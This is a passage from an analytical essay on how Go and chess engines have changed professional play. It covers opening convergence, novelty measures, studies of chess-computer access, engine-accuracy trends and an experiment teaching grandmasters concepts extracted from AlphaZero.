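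The more serious limitation is that in the 10,000 games an engine played against itself, it chose the moves in all four corners, for both sides. If a professional copies the engine in one corner but plays her own moves elsewhere, her game will soon differ from all of those games. The test makes it unlikely that professionals were replaying an engine's whole openings, but they could have taken their ideas for single corners from an engine.

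### New patterns in the corners

The best-known of these ideas is an early invasion of the corner. Players often start with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point and secure a little territory in the corner, while the owner of the first stone builds a wall facing the centre. Teachers told students not to invade early, because such a wall is most valuable when the board is nearly empty. Asia Business Daily's column *Go’s ‘SamSam’* (the Korean name for the 3-3 point) recalls that the early invasion was taboo and that AlphaGo's use of it embarrassed many teachers who had forbidden it.

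AlphaGo also changed how the invasion continues. The textbook sequence included several more exchanges that settled the corner but strengthened the wall. AlphaGo left them out, as Google DeepMind (2017) explained in a commentary. This made its stones slightly less secure, but it took the territory and gave away only moderate influence.

Choi and colleagues, who had earlier measured the quality of opening moves with Leela Zero, counted how often each corner pattern appears in 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. This collection is larger than the one in their earlier study, and it overlaps with but is not identical to the database Shin and colleagues used. A pattern is the first eight moves that the two players make alternately in one quarter of the board, whether or not a teacher would call it a joseki.

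For about 15 years, the four most common patterns together made up 8 to 13 percent of play. Soon after the first public engine appeared in February 2017, the top four's share rose to as much as 37 percent. The five patterns that had been most popular quickly fell out of use. Four of the five that replaced them had been rare, and the most common new pattern rose from almost nothing to 18.7 percent of play.

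Choi and colleagues also computed the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns, or the chance that two patterns picked at random from play are the same. The index rose tenfold, from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

A single pattern accounts for much of that. Its 18.7 percent share contributes 0.187², or 0.035, which is 70 percent of the index if the share and the index peaked in the same year. Without that pattern, the recalculated shares give an index of about 0.023, equivalent to 44 equally common patterns. So the rest of the repertoire also narrowed, but less than the repertoire as a whole.

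The measure may also miss some variety. Choi and colleagues found qualifying patterns in only three quarters of the games, partly because they dropped corners where the two players didn't alternate. That happens when one player plays elsewhere on the board and the other plays in the corner twice in a row. If players who train with engines leave corners unfinished more often, the measure leaves out some of their choices. But this could hardly explain a threefold rise in the share of the top four patterns.

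Other researchers have found that players are converging on the engines' own choices. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large data set of professional games, reports a sharp rise after 2016 in how often players choose the engine's preferred move, especially in the first 50 moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites an analysis of 300 years of human games, in which players' moves increasingly matched those of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. Professionals had apparently been moving slowly towards the engines' style long before they could learn from engines. The match rate then rose steeply from 2017.

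### The strongest players converged most

Choi and colleagues compared the top tenth of ranked professionals with the bottom tenth. Before 2017, corner patterns were about equally concentrated in both groups. Concentration then rose in both, but much more among the strongest players. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of play in the top group, up from about 4 percent in 2003, and 52.6 percent in the bottom group, up from about 2.5 percent.

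The researchers' explanation is that engines don't give reasons, so only very strong players can work out what a new pattern is for and how to continue after it. This is probably partly right, because many new patterns leave the corner unsettled, and a player who gets the first eight moves right can easily mishandle the next eight. But the data only record who plays the patterns. The best players also have the most time for study, meet the best-prepared opponents, and lose the most money if they fall behind, so they would converge faster even if nobody understood the patterns. In the team's other study, weaker professionals improved their moves more, but this doesn't conflict with faster convergence at the top, because weaker players had more errors to remove.

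Players now also spend less of their thinking time on corner patterns and more on the later stages, which no one can prepare for. They have evidently studied the corners beforehand, although their speed doesn't show whether they understand the patterns or have only memorized them. Korean professionals did not play better after their 50th move, even though the time saved should help them in the middle game.

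### How novelty and uniformity can rise together

An invented example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose professionals play 100 games a year and use 20 corner patterns, each of which opens five games. Each pattern is old and has appeared in thousands of earlier games. Every game therefore repeats an earlier one for 15 moves and becomes new at move 16, which gives a Novelty Index of 44. The four most common patterns account for 20 percent of games, and the concentration index is 0.05.

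Now an engine recommends a corner pattern that no professional has played. The pattern takes up the first eight moves of the game and differs from the old lines at move 5. The next year, all 100 games open with it and differ from one another from move 9 onward. The first game is new from move 5, so it scores 55. The other 99 repeat its first eight moves and are new only from move 9, so each scores 51.

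| | Old patterns | One new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average Novelty Index | 44 | 51 |
| Share of the four commonest patterns | 20 percent | 100 percent |
| Concentration index | 0.05 | 1 |

The novelty index has risen by seven points even though the variety of corner patterns has disappeared. All 100 players copied the same idea, but their games still look more original than last year's because hardly anyone has explored the positions that follow it. The index doesn't measure whether the moves where the games diverge are inventive or routine.

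Real openings are less extreme. Players usually occupy all four corners before they fight in any of them, and no pattern accounts for more than about a fifth of play. Still, the same effect occurs on a smaller scale whenever many players switch to a new pattern at once. It also helps explain a report in Fanatical Futurist that many players say the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to an engine's suggestions. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the finding that 99 percent of games are unlike any earlier game by move 21. But a player who sees the same few corner patterns in game after game will feel that she has seen it all before, even when the whole-board position is new.

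It is unknown how much of the observed jump in novelty comes from this effect. Researchers could find out by computing the Novelty Index separately for each corner, or by comparing each game only with a fixed number of recent games on the same line. If the jump remained, it would be much better evidence that professionals had become more inventive.

In the example's third year, a game that opens with the new pattern has 100 predecessors, and some games will follow one of them past move 9. If players keep the pattern for many years, novelty should fall back towards its old level while concentration stays high. The surge in novelty would then last only while players were switching to the pattern, and corners could stay uniform after it ended.

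### Openings since 2021

Both studies stop in 2021. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) extends the record to 2024 and covers 118,348 games between humans since 1600, including 31,559 from 2016 or later. It looks mainly at Black's first move and White's reply. There are 16,902 ways to play these two moves, not counting rotations and reflections of the board, but players have used only 256 of them, and eight make up 90 percent of games.

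Beheim measures variety as an effective number of openings, which is the number of equally common openings that would be as diverse as the actual mix. He also measures how much the mix changes from year to year. That change spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its level before AlphaGo, and the same is true of moves 3 to 5. No new family of openings appeared. This roughly matches the burst of change followed by calm that the invented example suggests, although Beheim's measure is not the Novelty Index and doesn't cover later play in the corners.

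Beheim found that, since the Second World War, variety in the first two moves was greatest in the early 1980s and lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. It rose moderately when the engines arrived, which complicates the idea that they made openings uniform. Beheim connects the long decline with changes in who plays whom. Professionals used to form many small groups and now form a few large ones, so a good idea reaches everyone quickly and the alternatives disappear. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on people and AI creating together, uses this finding to warn that anyone who attributes convergence to AI must separate the engine's effect from that of the networks that spread its ideas.

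The timing helps separate the effect of engines on corner patterns from that of online networks. Online servers had connected Go players since the early 1990s, and large game databases existed well before 2017, yet the share of the top four patterns stayed flat until the engines came out. The engines are therefore the most likely cause of the jump that followed, and the networks may explain why it happened so quickly. The decline in variety in the first two moves ended before the engines existed, so they can't have caused it.

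Both levels can be seen in one common opening, in which both players start on the 4-4 points of neighbouring corners. The variety of its continuations grew enormously between 1992 and 2015 and then shrank after 2016, although players still began the game in the same way. This decline agrees with what Choi and colleagues found in the corners.

The favourite patterns have probably changed since, because engines' preferred moves change between versions. A hobbyist's analysis, 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, reports that the 3-3 invasion was once Leela Zero's most common way to approach a 4-4 stone, but that a later version preferred the traditional approach from outside the corner. A measure of concentration would not detect such a switch if everyone made it at the same time.

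Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) have the most recent data, from 1980 to 2026. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, they study what kind of position players reach. They treat the groups of stones and the contested areas on a board as points in a network. To measure the links, they place a stone at random and have KataGo estimate how ownership of each area shifts. Two groups are strongly linked if they are close together and such stones tend to change the prospects of both at once. The overall "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which is high when many parts of the board depend on each other, so that a player can't settle one fight without affecting others.

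By this measure, professional games since 2016 are more entangled than those from 2000 to 2015. Tension peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its pre-2016 level. So playing the same corner sequences has not led to simpler or quieter games.

This result needs careful interpretation because high tension does not indicate skill. Random play produces the most tension for most of the game, and amateurs produce more than masters. The rise in tension began after 2008, and Cerioli and colleagues associate it with early Go programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were far too weak to teach professionals much, so something else probably started the trend. In balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game, which suggests that professionals have become more willing to enter complicated positions without fully mastering them.

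### Whether convergence is a loss

Giving up the old patterns may be no loss if the new ones are better. Choi and colleagues found that the new favourites keep the two sides' chances closer to equal at each step, as a standard pattern should. Some of the old variety therefore consisted of small mistakes that players could not detect before engines could measure those chances. People in any field drop methods that turn out to be worse, and counting only the number of methods would make each such improvement look like a decline.

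Engines that learned without any human games ended up with many of the openings that humans already used. Beheim takes this as evidence that centuries of human trial and error had worked rather well. If humans and engines independently find the same opening, it is probably good. Some of the agreement between them is of this kind, but human play after 2017 no longer counts as independent.

One argument for still playing the old patterns is that the better ones gain so little. Suppose an old pattern lowers a player's win rate by one percentage point in total. A Korean professional loses about 3.5 points on an average move, so the whole pattern loses her less than a third as much as one ordinary move. She could easily win that back if the pattern led to positions that she knew well and her opponent did not. The engine's win rate doesn't account for this because it forecasts engine play. Choi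 and colleagues worry that players now put the engine's numbers above their own characters and preferences. Many professionals regret the loss of personal style, and Beheim compares Go with baseball and basketball, where statistical analysis improved results but made the games less attractive to watch.

Uniformity also makes mistakes harder to discover. When professionals used 200 patterns, their games slowly tested all of them, and patterns that kept losing went out of fashion. Once everybody plays the same few, game results provide almost no information about the rest. If an engine underrates a pattern and all professionals study with closely related engines, they will all drop it, and no one will discover the error from their games.

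Professionals deferred to authority before engines, sometimes on thin evidence. Beheim describes an eighth move on the upper side in a particular opening that became popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. An engine is a far better judge than any human, so following it will lead to fewer such mistakes. But Go Seigen commented on only a few moves, while an engine ranks every move on the board and every professional can see the same ranking within hours.

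Convergence seems to have modestly improved the quality of play. But it leaves professionals with less experience of their own to check the engine against, a drawback that would show only when an engine was wrong about a pattern. Something like this may already have happened with the 3-3 invasion. In *Has AI taught us anything new recently?*, a thread on a players' forum, one contributor explains that people first copied a continuation from a version of AlphaGo that had learned partly from human games, and dropped it when engines trained without human games rated another higher. If the account is right, players relied on an engine both when they adopted a slightly inferior pattern and when they gave it up.

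## What chess records show over a longer period

The large studies of move quality in Go end between 2019 and 2021, when professionals had used open engines for four years at most. Chess players could buy a computer opponent in 1977, and by the mid-2000s the best program for an ordinary PC was stronger than the world champion. The chess record is longer but harder to interpret, because chess programs improved gradually and the strong ones reached players at about the same time as the internet.

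### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

The first home chess computers went on sale in the West in 1977. Players in the Soviet Union had almost none until 1989, because no Soviet factory made a competitive machine and a Western embargo made it nearly impossible to import devices with microchips. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this gap as a natural experiment, following about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union between 1970 and 2000.

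The comparison uses changes in the players' Elo ratings. If Western players gain 20 points over some years and Soviet players of the same age gain 9, the 11-point difference is the estimated effect of the computers. A permanent difference between the regions, such as better Soviet coaching, does not affect this estimate, but anything else that changed in only one region around 1977 would.

Gaessler and Piezunka's actual estimate is also about 11 rating points, which raises a player's expected score in 100 games against a formerly equal opponent from 50 to 51.6. This small gain is an average over all players who lived in the West, including those who never used a chess computer. If half of them used one, the gain per user would be 22 rating points. Ratings also don't reflect gains that opponents share, and Western players often played each other. In games between the two regions, access to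 computers raised the chance of winning by six percentage points, more than an 11-point rating advantage would normally produce.

Western and Soviet players' ratings moved in parallel before 1977, separated while only the West had chess computers, and converged again after 1989. The convergence is weaker evidence of the computers' effect than the separation, because the collapse of the Soviet Union changed much else in the lives of its chess players.

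More convincingly, the gain was concentrated among players rated below the best computer on sale that year. When the researchers reran the calculation as if the computers had been 250 or 500 points stronger, the pattern faded. Rising Western incomes are unlikely to explain this, because any benefit from them would have reached players above the best computer's rating too. A computer evidently doesn't have to be superhuman to be useful, as long as it is better than the person practising with it. Grandmasters therefore had to wait about two decades longer than club players for a computer that could help them.

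Early machines tended to open the same way whenever they had White, so their owners usually took White themselves. If practice with computers caused the gain, Western players should have improved more with White than with Black. Their moves did improve more with White, by 0.71 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move against 0.38 with Black, but that difference could be due to chance. Over all moves, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. This may be partly because average centipawn loss is a very noisy measure. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that losing a given number of centipawns matters much less in a won position than in an equal one.

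Chess computers partly replaced other players. Players in countries with few tournaments gained the most from them, and players with access to a stronger machine entered fewer tournaments. Korean Go professionals similarly gave up group study forty years later.

### What a computer opponent did not teach

Computers don't make mistakes from fatigue or lost concentration, so players who practise against them see fewer such mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka expected these players to be worse at exploiting them. They examined 93,306 games between Western and Soviet players, counting a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was in the worst tenth. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to computers. The increase was 2.8 points smaller for players with access.

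The players with computers were still more likely to win these games, by 7.7 percentage points when the opponent didn't blunder and by about five when he did. A blunder raised their chances by less, but some of that difference may be arithmetic, because a blunder can't add a win to a game the player would have won anyway.

The explanation is also less certain than the result. Computers of the late 1970s played like amateurs at best and made many mistakes, though perhaps more predictable ones than a tired human makes. Nobody recorded what the players practised or how often. The idea that people learn about human weakness from humans is plausible, but these games support it only indirectly.

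### A century of moves scored by an engine

*Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared the moves in more than 24,000 professional games with an engine's choices. The games involved world champions and their opponents and were played from 1890 to 2014, according to the journal's press release on Scimex. A typical player improved steeply until the early twenties, peaked at about 35 and then declined. Later generations played better than earlier ones, especially when young. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that performance rose sharply in the 1990s, as players gained access to chess programs.

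However, the improvement in chess began long before anyone owned a chess computer. Engines can only have sped it up, and that is much harder to detect than the rise in Go, which followed a period without improvement.

Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the shift towards younger ages to cohort effects rather than period effects. A period effect would raise the performance of everyone who played in 1998, whatever their age, while a cohort effect would raise the performance of everyone born in 1980 throughout their careers. If professionals improved simply by using an engine, one would expect a period effect. A cohort effect suggests that players benefit from what is available while they are growing up, which could include engines but also better coaching and more tournaments. Strittmatter and colleagues point to greater experience, possibly a result of digital training, and modern professionals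 play far more games than those of a century ago. Separating the two effects statistically also requires extra assumptions, because a player's age and birth year together determine the calendar year.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed a much larger sample, 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. They took the tournament games of each year's 20 best players, 20 best juniors (under 20) and 20 best seniors (over 65), leaving out the first ten moves and everything after move 60. Their main measure, accuracy, converts Stockfish's evaluations into chances of winning, so losing a pawn in a decided game lowers accuracy only slightly.

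The top 20's accuracy was roughly flat until the mid-1990s, rose until the early 2010s and then levelled off. A statistical search found no abrupt changes in the top 20's accuracy, but it found a clear jump in the juniors' around 1999, followed by slower growth. That date fits well with Gaessler and Piezunka's finding. PC programs only matched the very best humans between 2002 and 2006, but the leading juniors were about 200 rating points weaker, so by 1999 a good program could probably beat most of them.

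### Engines, databases and the internet

The internet also gave the juniors of 1999 new access to game collections and opponents from all over the world. Bilalić and colleagues rightly call their evidence for the engines' role in the 1990s largely circumstantial. They report a correlation of 0.75 between the top 20's accuracy and the strength of the best available engine, but any two quantities that rise over the same 36 years will correlate, and the number of households with an internet connection would probably correlate with accuracy about as strongly.

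The ages at which prodigies earn the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, are ambiguous in the same way. Bobby Fischer's record of 15 years and six months stood from 1958 until Judit Polgar broke it by two months in 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and seven months, and it has since fallen by only three months. Something made it possible to learn chess much faster in the 1990s, but these ages can't be used to separate the effect of engines from that of databases.

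The gains are small enough that preparation alone could account for them. Between 1995 and 2010, the top 20's share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by around two percentage points, compared with more than eight in the study by Strittmatter and colleagues. The first ten moves are left out, so a 40-move game includes 30 counted moves per player, and two points amount to 0.6 extra matching moves per game. If half of a player's moves would have matched anyway, she could achieve this by memorizing 1.2 more moves of each opening. Modern preparation often continues well beyond move ten, so these memorized moves can be among those counted.

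Neural-network engines transformed professional Go openings but had no visible effect on the best chess players' accuracy. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier conference abstract by Bilalic and Vaci, had reported from 2.8 million moves that a substantial improvement coincided with these engines, but the larger sample did not show one. Chess professionals had already been training with superhuman programs for more than a decade. The new engines added less than 30 rating points to the programs' advantage of several hundred over humans, a far smaller jump than Go professionals faced.

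The difference between Go and chess also depends on which moves the researchers scored. The measured improvement in Go is nearly all in the opening, and Bilalić and colleagues left most of the opening out of their chess analysis. A chess study that scored only moves 1 to 15 might well find a large gain too.

A player's accuracy and results can also diverge. Magnus Carlsen, who in 2019 called AlphaZero his hero, went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020. He also began to give up pieces more readily for long-term activity. His accuracy in those years was high, but it had been higher in 2012 and 2013. It fell in 2020 and 2021, as did the accuracy of most other top players. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that this may have been due to faster games and the pandemic, when people played tournaments from home.

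The most recent evidence, on play after the pandemic, comes from Ben-Moshe and Genesove's *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). Ratings don't change when everyone improves together, but the paper partly gets around this problem by using draw rates, which are higher among strong players. If two players rated 2300 now draw as often as two players rated 2350 did before the pandemic, both have probably become stronger, even though their ratings are the same. A shift of this kind, larger for lower-rated players, accounts for more than 90 percent of the change in the results of classical (slow) games.

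Ben-Moshe and Genesove attribute this to new technology spreading to players at every level, with weaker players gaining most. That agrees with the results from the 1980s, but the technology isn't necessarily engines, since many people also played online during the lockdowns. More draws don't always mean better play, because two players who have memorized the same drawn line will draw without having improved at anything else.

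### Openings from memory

Draws of this kind became a serious problem for elite chess. When both players play 10 to 20 memorized, engine-checked moves that lead to equality, neither has to solve a problem until the game is half over, and by then there may be few chances left to win. In the 2018 world championship match, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve classical games over more than 50 hours, and Carlsen kept the title by winning the faster tiebreak games. After another long match in 2021, he declined to defend it again. Jacobs reports that he moved towards faster games, in which preparation matters less and errors are more common, though he also won the classical Norway Chess tournament in 2025.

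Two very strong players of almost equal skill would draw often even without preparation, because a small advantage in chess is usually not enough to win, so the twelve draws don't prove that the players were merely playing moves they had prepared. But engines did take away one traditional way to win. Before engines, a grandmaster could spend months on a new idea in a well-known opening and expect it to give her an advantage. Now her opponent can find the best answer to almost any such idea at home, with the same program. Peter Doggers, who wrote a book on the modern history of chess, told Bloomberg that players gave up on clear opening advantages some years ago and now look for surprises.

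At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, the Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu faced the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most analysed openings. He chose a reply that engines had long rated below the alternatives. The commentator Peter Leko, a former challenger for the world title, hadn't seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself from that point, and lost. At the same tournament, Hikaru Nakamura chose a slightly inferior and little-studied branch of a mainstream opening, but drew.

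### Why a second-best move can be the better choice

Suppose White can follow the main line, which both players know by heart, or turn into a rare sideline that the engine ranks a little lower. From the main line White scores 52 points per 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. In the sideline she would score only 47 against perfect replies. But Black has to find four difficult replies in a row, and he finds each of them 80 percent of the time. He then finds all four in 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of games. In the other 59 percent he slips somewhere, and White scores 65. Her average is

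0.41 × 47 + 0.59 × 65 ≈ 57.6

White loses five points by playing the sideline against a perfect opponent but gains almost six against this one. The advantage disappears if Black finds each of the four replies 92 percent of the time. If he has studied the line and knows them all, White is five points worse off. Her game will be in the databases within hours, so she can't count on the same surprise for long.

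Lappo et al. (2023) studied how moves spread among leading chess players over several decades. They found that in certain positions players seem to favour a move partly because it is rare. They suggest that engines and online broadcasts of tournaments may have encouraged such habits.

The engine's score doesn't show how difficult the replies are. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposed a way to calculate it. His formula gives a player's chance of finding the best move as

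1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the gap in centipawns between the best and second-best moves, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference that the player can reliably notice. Barthelemy uses about 10 for an expert and 100 for a beginner. With a gap of 20 centipawns, the expert finds the best move 88 percent of the time and the beginner 55 percent. Over a sequence of eight such moves, counting both sides, the expert gets everything right about 36 percent of the time and the beginner less than 1 percent, although both see the same evaluation on the screen.

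Barthelemy applied the formula to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Neither side was ahead by as much as a pawn in 64 percent of them, and experts faced hard sequences most often in these near-equal positions. However, he calculated the difficulty from the engine's numbers and didn't check it against the players' mistakes.

The formula also misses the positions that a player like Praggnanandhaa is looking for. It rates a position as difficult when the gap between moves is small, but choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal moves does little harm. A good surprise leaves the opponent with one adequate reply that looks wrong and several natural ones that lose. The gap there is large, so the formula, which doesn't account for how moves look to humans, rates a hard position as easy.

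### Whose judgment it is

A player who chooses the sideline accepts the engine's view that her move is second best, and she has usually checked at home that it is only slightly weaker. She doesn't need to notice when an engine is wrong to do this, so her choice isn't evidence of an independent standpoint. In the example, the figures of 52 and 47 and the list of replies that Black needs to find could all come from her engine.

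Her own contribution is the 80 percent. An ordinary engine evaluates moves as if both sides will play as well as it does, so it doesn't favor a move that this particular opponent will misunderstand. She has to judge what he has studied, which positions he dislikes and how he behaves when he is short of time. This judgment may well help a grandmaster more than a slightly better feel for the evaluation would. But a network like the one AlphaGo used to predict human moves could also learn to predict human mistakes.

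The game records don't show how much preparation went into a surprise move. Praggnanandhaa may have spent weeks on his move with an engine or decided on it that morning. His play after both sides had run out of preparation is better evidence of what he understood, but it comes from only one game.

The German grandmaster and trainer Jan Gustafsson calls the opposite habit "hitting spacebar", after the key that makes a program play its top move. Someone who prepares this way looks strong while the opponent follows the prepared moves, but may lose without knowing why once the opponent deviates. A surprise is meant to leave the opponent playing without preparation, but the player who springs it can end up unprepared too if her own analysis runs out first. She also needs to punish the opponent's mistake, or she will not score the 65 points in the example. If Gaessler and Piezunka are right, punishing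 mistakes is the skill that practice against computers develops least.

Deliberate second-best moves also make the accuracy studies harder to interpret. Entering the sideline lowers White's accuracy score although it is a good decision, and both players will probably make more errors in the unfamiliar position that follows. If more players now choose such lines, average accuracy could stagnate or fall while players become better at beating one another. This may have contributed a little to the decline of 2020 and 2021, but nobody has tested it.

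### Unfamiliar starting positions

Freestyle chess, which Carlsen promotes, limits memorization more directly by shuffling the pieces on each side's back row. The bishops must stand on opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible starting positions, including the ordinary one. If the organizers draw the position shortly before the game, hardly anyone can have useful preparation for it, and the players must think from the first move.

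Professionals playing freestyle chess, where the starting position is shuffled, can't rely on memorized openings, but they still use everything else they have learned from engines. A professional who has seen an early advance of the rook's pawn work in thousands of engine games will consider it in a freestyle game too. Her freestyle results can show that she still plays well without a memorized opening, but not whether she understands why such moves work.

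The format would still allow a better comparison than the existing records do. Researchers could score the first 15 moves of the same players in ordinary and freestyle games and see how far their accuracy drops. Everyone should do worse on a shuffled board, so researchers would need to compare the drop for players who grew up with engines with the drop for older players of the same rating. If the players who grew up with engines lost much more accuracy, much of their advantage in ordinary openings must come from memory. If both groups lost about the same amount, the players who grew up with engines would have learned something they can use in positions they have never seen. Both groups would need to play from the same starting positions, because some of the 960 are harder than others.

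## Experiments in teaching players what an engine knows

Game records, even from shuffled chess, only show what players did in the positions they reached. In an experiment, researchers can choose the positions, control how much help players get, and then take the help away. Two chess experiments have done this with help from engines. In one, four of the world's best grandmasters studied ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero. In the other, 216 club players trained for twelve weeks, some with a button that revealed the best move.

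### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so its network might not have represented any concepts that a human player would recognize. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested this by probing the network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. In probing, researchers label many positions with the value of a human concept, such as how safe White's king is, and record the activity inside the network as it processes each position. If a simple weighted sum of that activity predicts the label in new positions, the network represents the concept in some form. They found many human concepts this way. The journal version adds that the program's opening play developed rapidly at about the stage of training when many of these concepts appeared. Networks may represent human concepts less clearly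 in their deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network of grandmaster strength and could identify human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones.

### Finding a concept nobody has named

Probing can only find concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

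The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network represents it as a direction in its internal activity. Each unit in a layer of the network has a numerical value for a given position. A direction is a list of weights, one per unit. Multiplying each unit's value by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept.

To find the weights, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. If AlphaZero had a reason for its preference, something should be more present along the preferred line than along the others. They therefore solved this problem for the weights v:

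minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum pushes most weights to zero, so the concept involves few units.

Suppose a layer had only three units. After one move, their values are (2, 1, 4) in the preferred line and (1, 3, 1) in the rejected line. After two moves, they are (1, 4, 5) and (3, 2, 2). Only the third unit is higher in the preferred line both times, so a direction that puts all its weight on that unit satisfies both conditions. A real layer can have over 16,000 units, and a real concept has to satisfy many more comparisons.

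The researchers applied this method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero probably learned late any idea that separates two such strong versions. They searched two layers of the network where AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activity had 8,269 independent dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The researchers take this difference as evidence of knowledge that humans lack. But AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network would probably respond to them in more detail even if they contained nothing new to humans.

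### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Most directions found this way are useless, because they fit only one position or restate something familiar. Schut and colleagues first filtered out those that another program couldn't learn from. For each direction they collected prototypes, which are positions where it separates AlphaZero's preferred line from worse ones. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the directions.

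A student that trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than one that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but it also improved more on random test positions. The prototypes may therefore be good teaching material in general, so it is harder to conclude that a student learned one particular concept from them.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main patterns of activity that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and again from the patterns that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 percent. About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. "New" here means roughly "poorly represented in human games", so a plan that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could also pass.

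In one prototype of a surviving concept, White can develop a bishop to e3 on move nine, which is the natural move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3, so the only difference is that Black's pawn has moved. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. White is better here because the pawn's move to h6 has left Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

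### Four grandmasters before and after

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to solve four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

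| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25 percent) | 24 of 51 (47 percent) |

All four grandmasters improved, although the first accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions and the fourth's gain could easily be luck. They could not have improved by memorizing the answers, because the test puzzles were new to them.

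The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. With that pattern and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. At that minimum, the gain is about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which most researchers would still accept as significant. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 percent of the time.

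A larger problem is that the study has no control group. The grandmasters might have done better in the third phase because they had got used to the puzzles, or because they had learned that AlphaZero's answer is often the move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway and are harder to influence in this way. That may be so, but a player who solved none of the first 12 puzzles could have improved a lot just by getting used to the task.

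The researchers also trained the student program on random positions, which gave them a proper comparison. They could have done something similar with the grandmasters by giving each of them a few puzzles on concepts they had not studied. If a grandmaster improved as much on those as on the concepts they had studied, they would have learned something general about how AlphaZero plays.

The experiment shows that world-class players can come closer to AlphaZero's choices in unfamiliar positions after studying 12 to 16 solved examples, at least for a short time. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The gain probably isn't all chance, but four players are too few to tell how much of it came from the concepts.

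The concept was also supposed to apply in every puzzle, so a player who had learned to prefer strange quiet moves would score well without knowing when such moves are bad. A harder test would include similar-looking positions where the natural move is best, such as one where the queen sacrifice loses even with the pawn on h6. Like match rates, the scores count the engine's choice as correct, so they can't show whether a grandmaster learned to judge positions independently of the engine.

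### Whether the grandmasters could state the concepts

The grandmasters could explain individual moves. One gave a good, conventional explanation of a quiet queen move, saying that it stopped a knight from reaching e4, protected a pawn on f4 and prepared an advance on the other side of the board. They also called some of AlphaZero's ideas new or unnatural, and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

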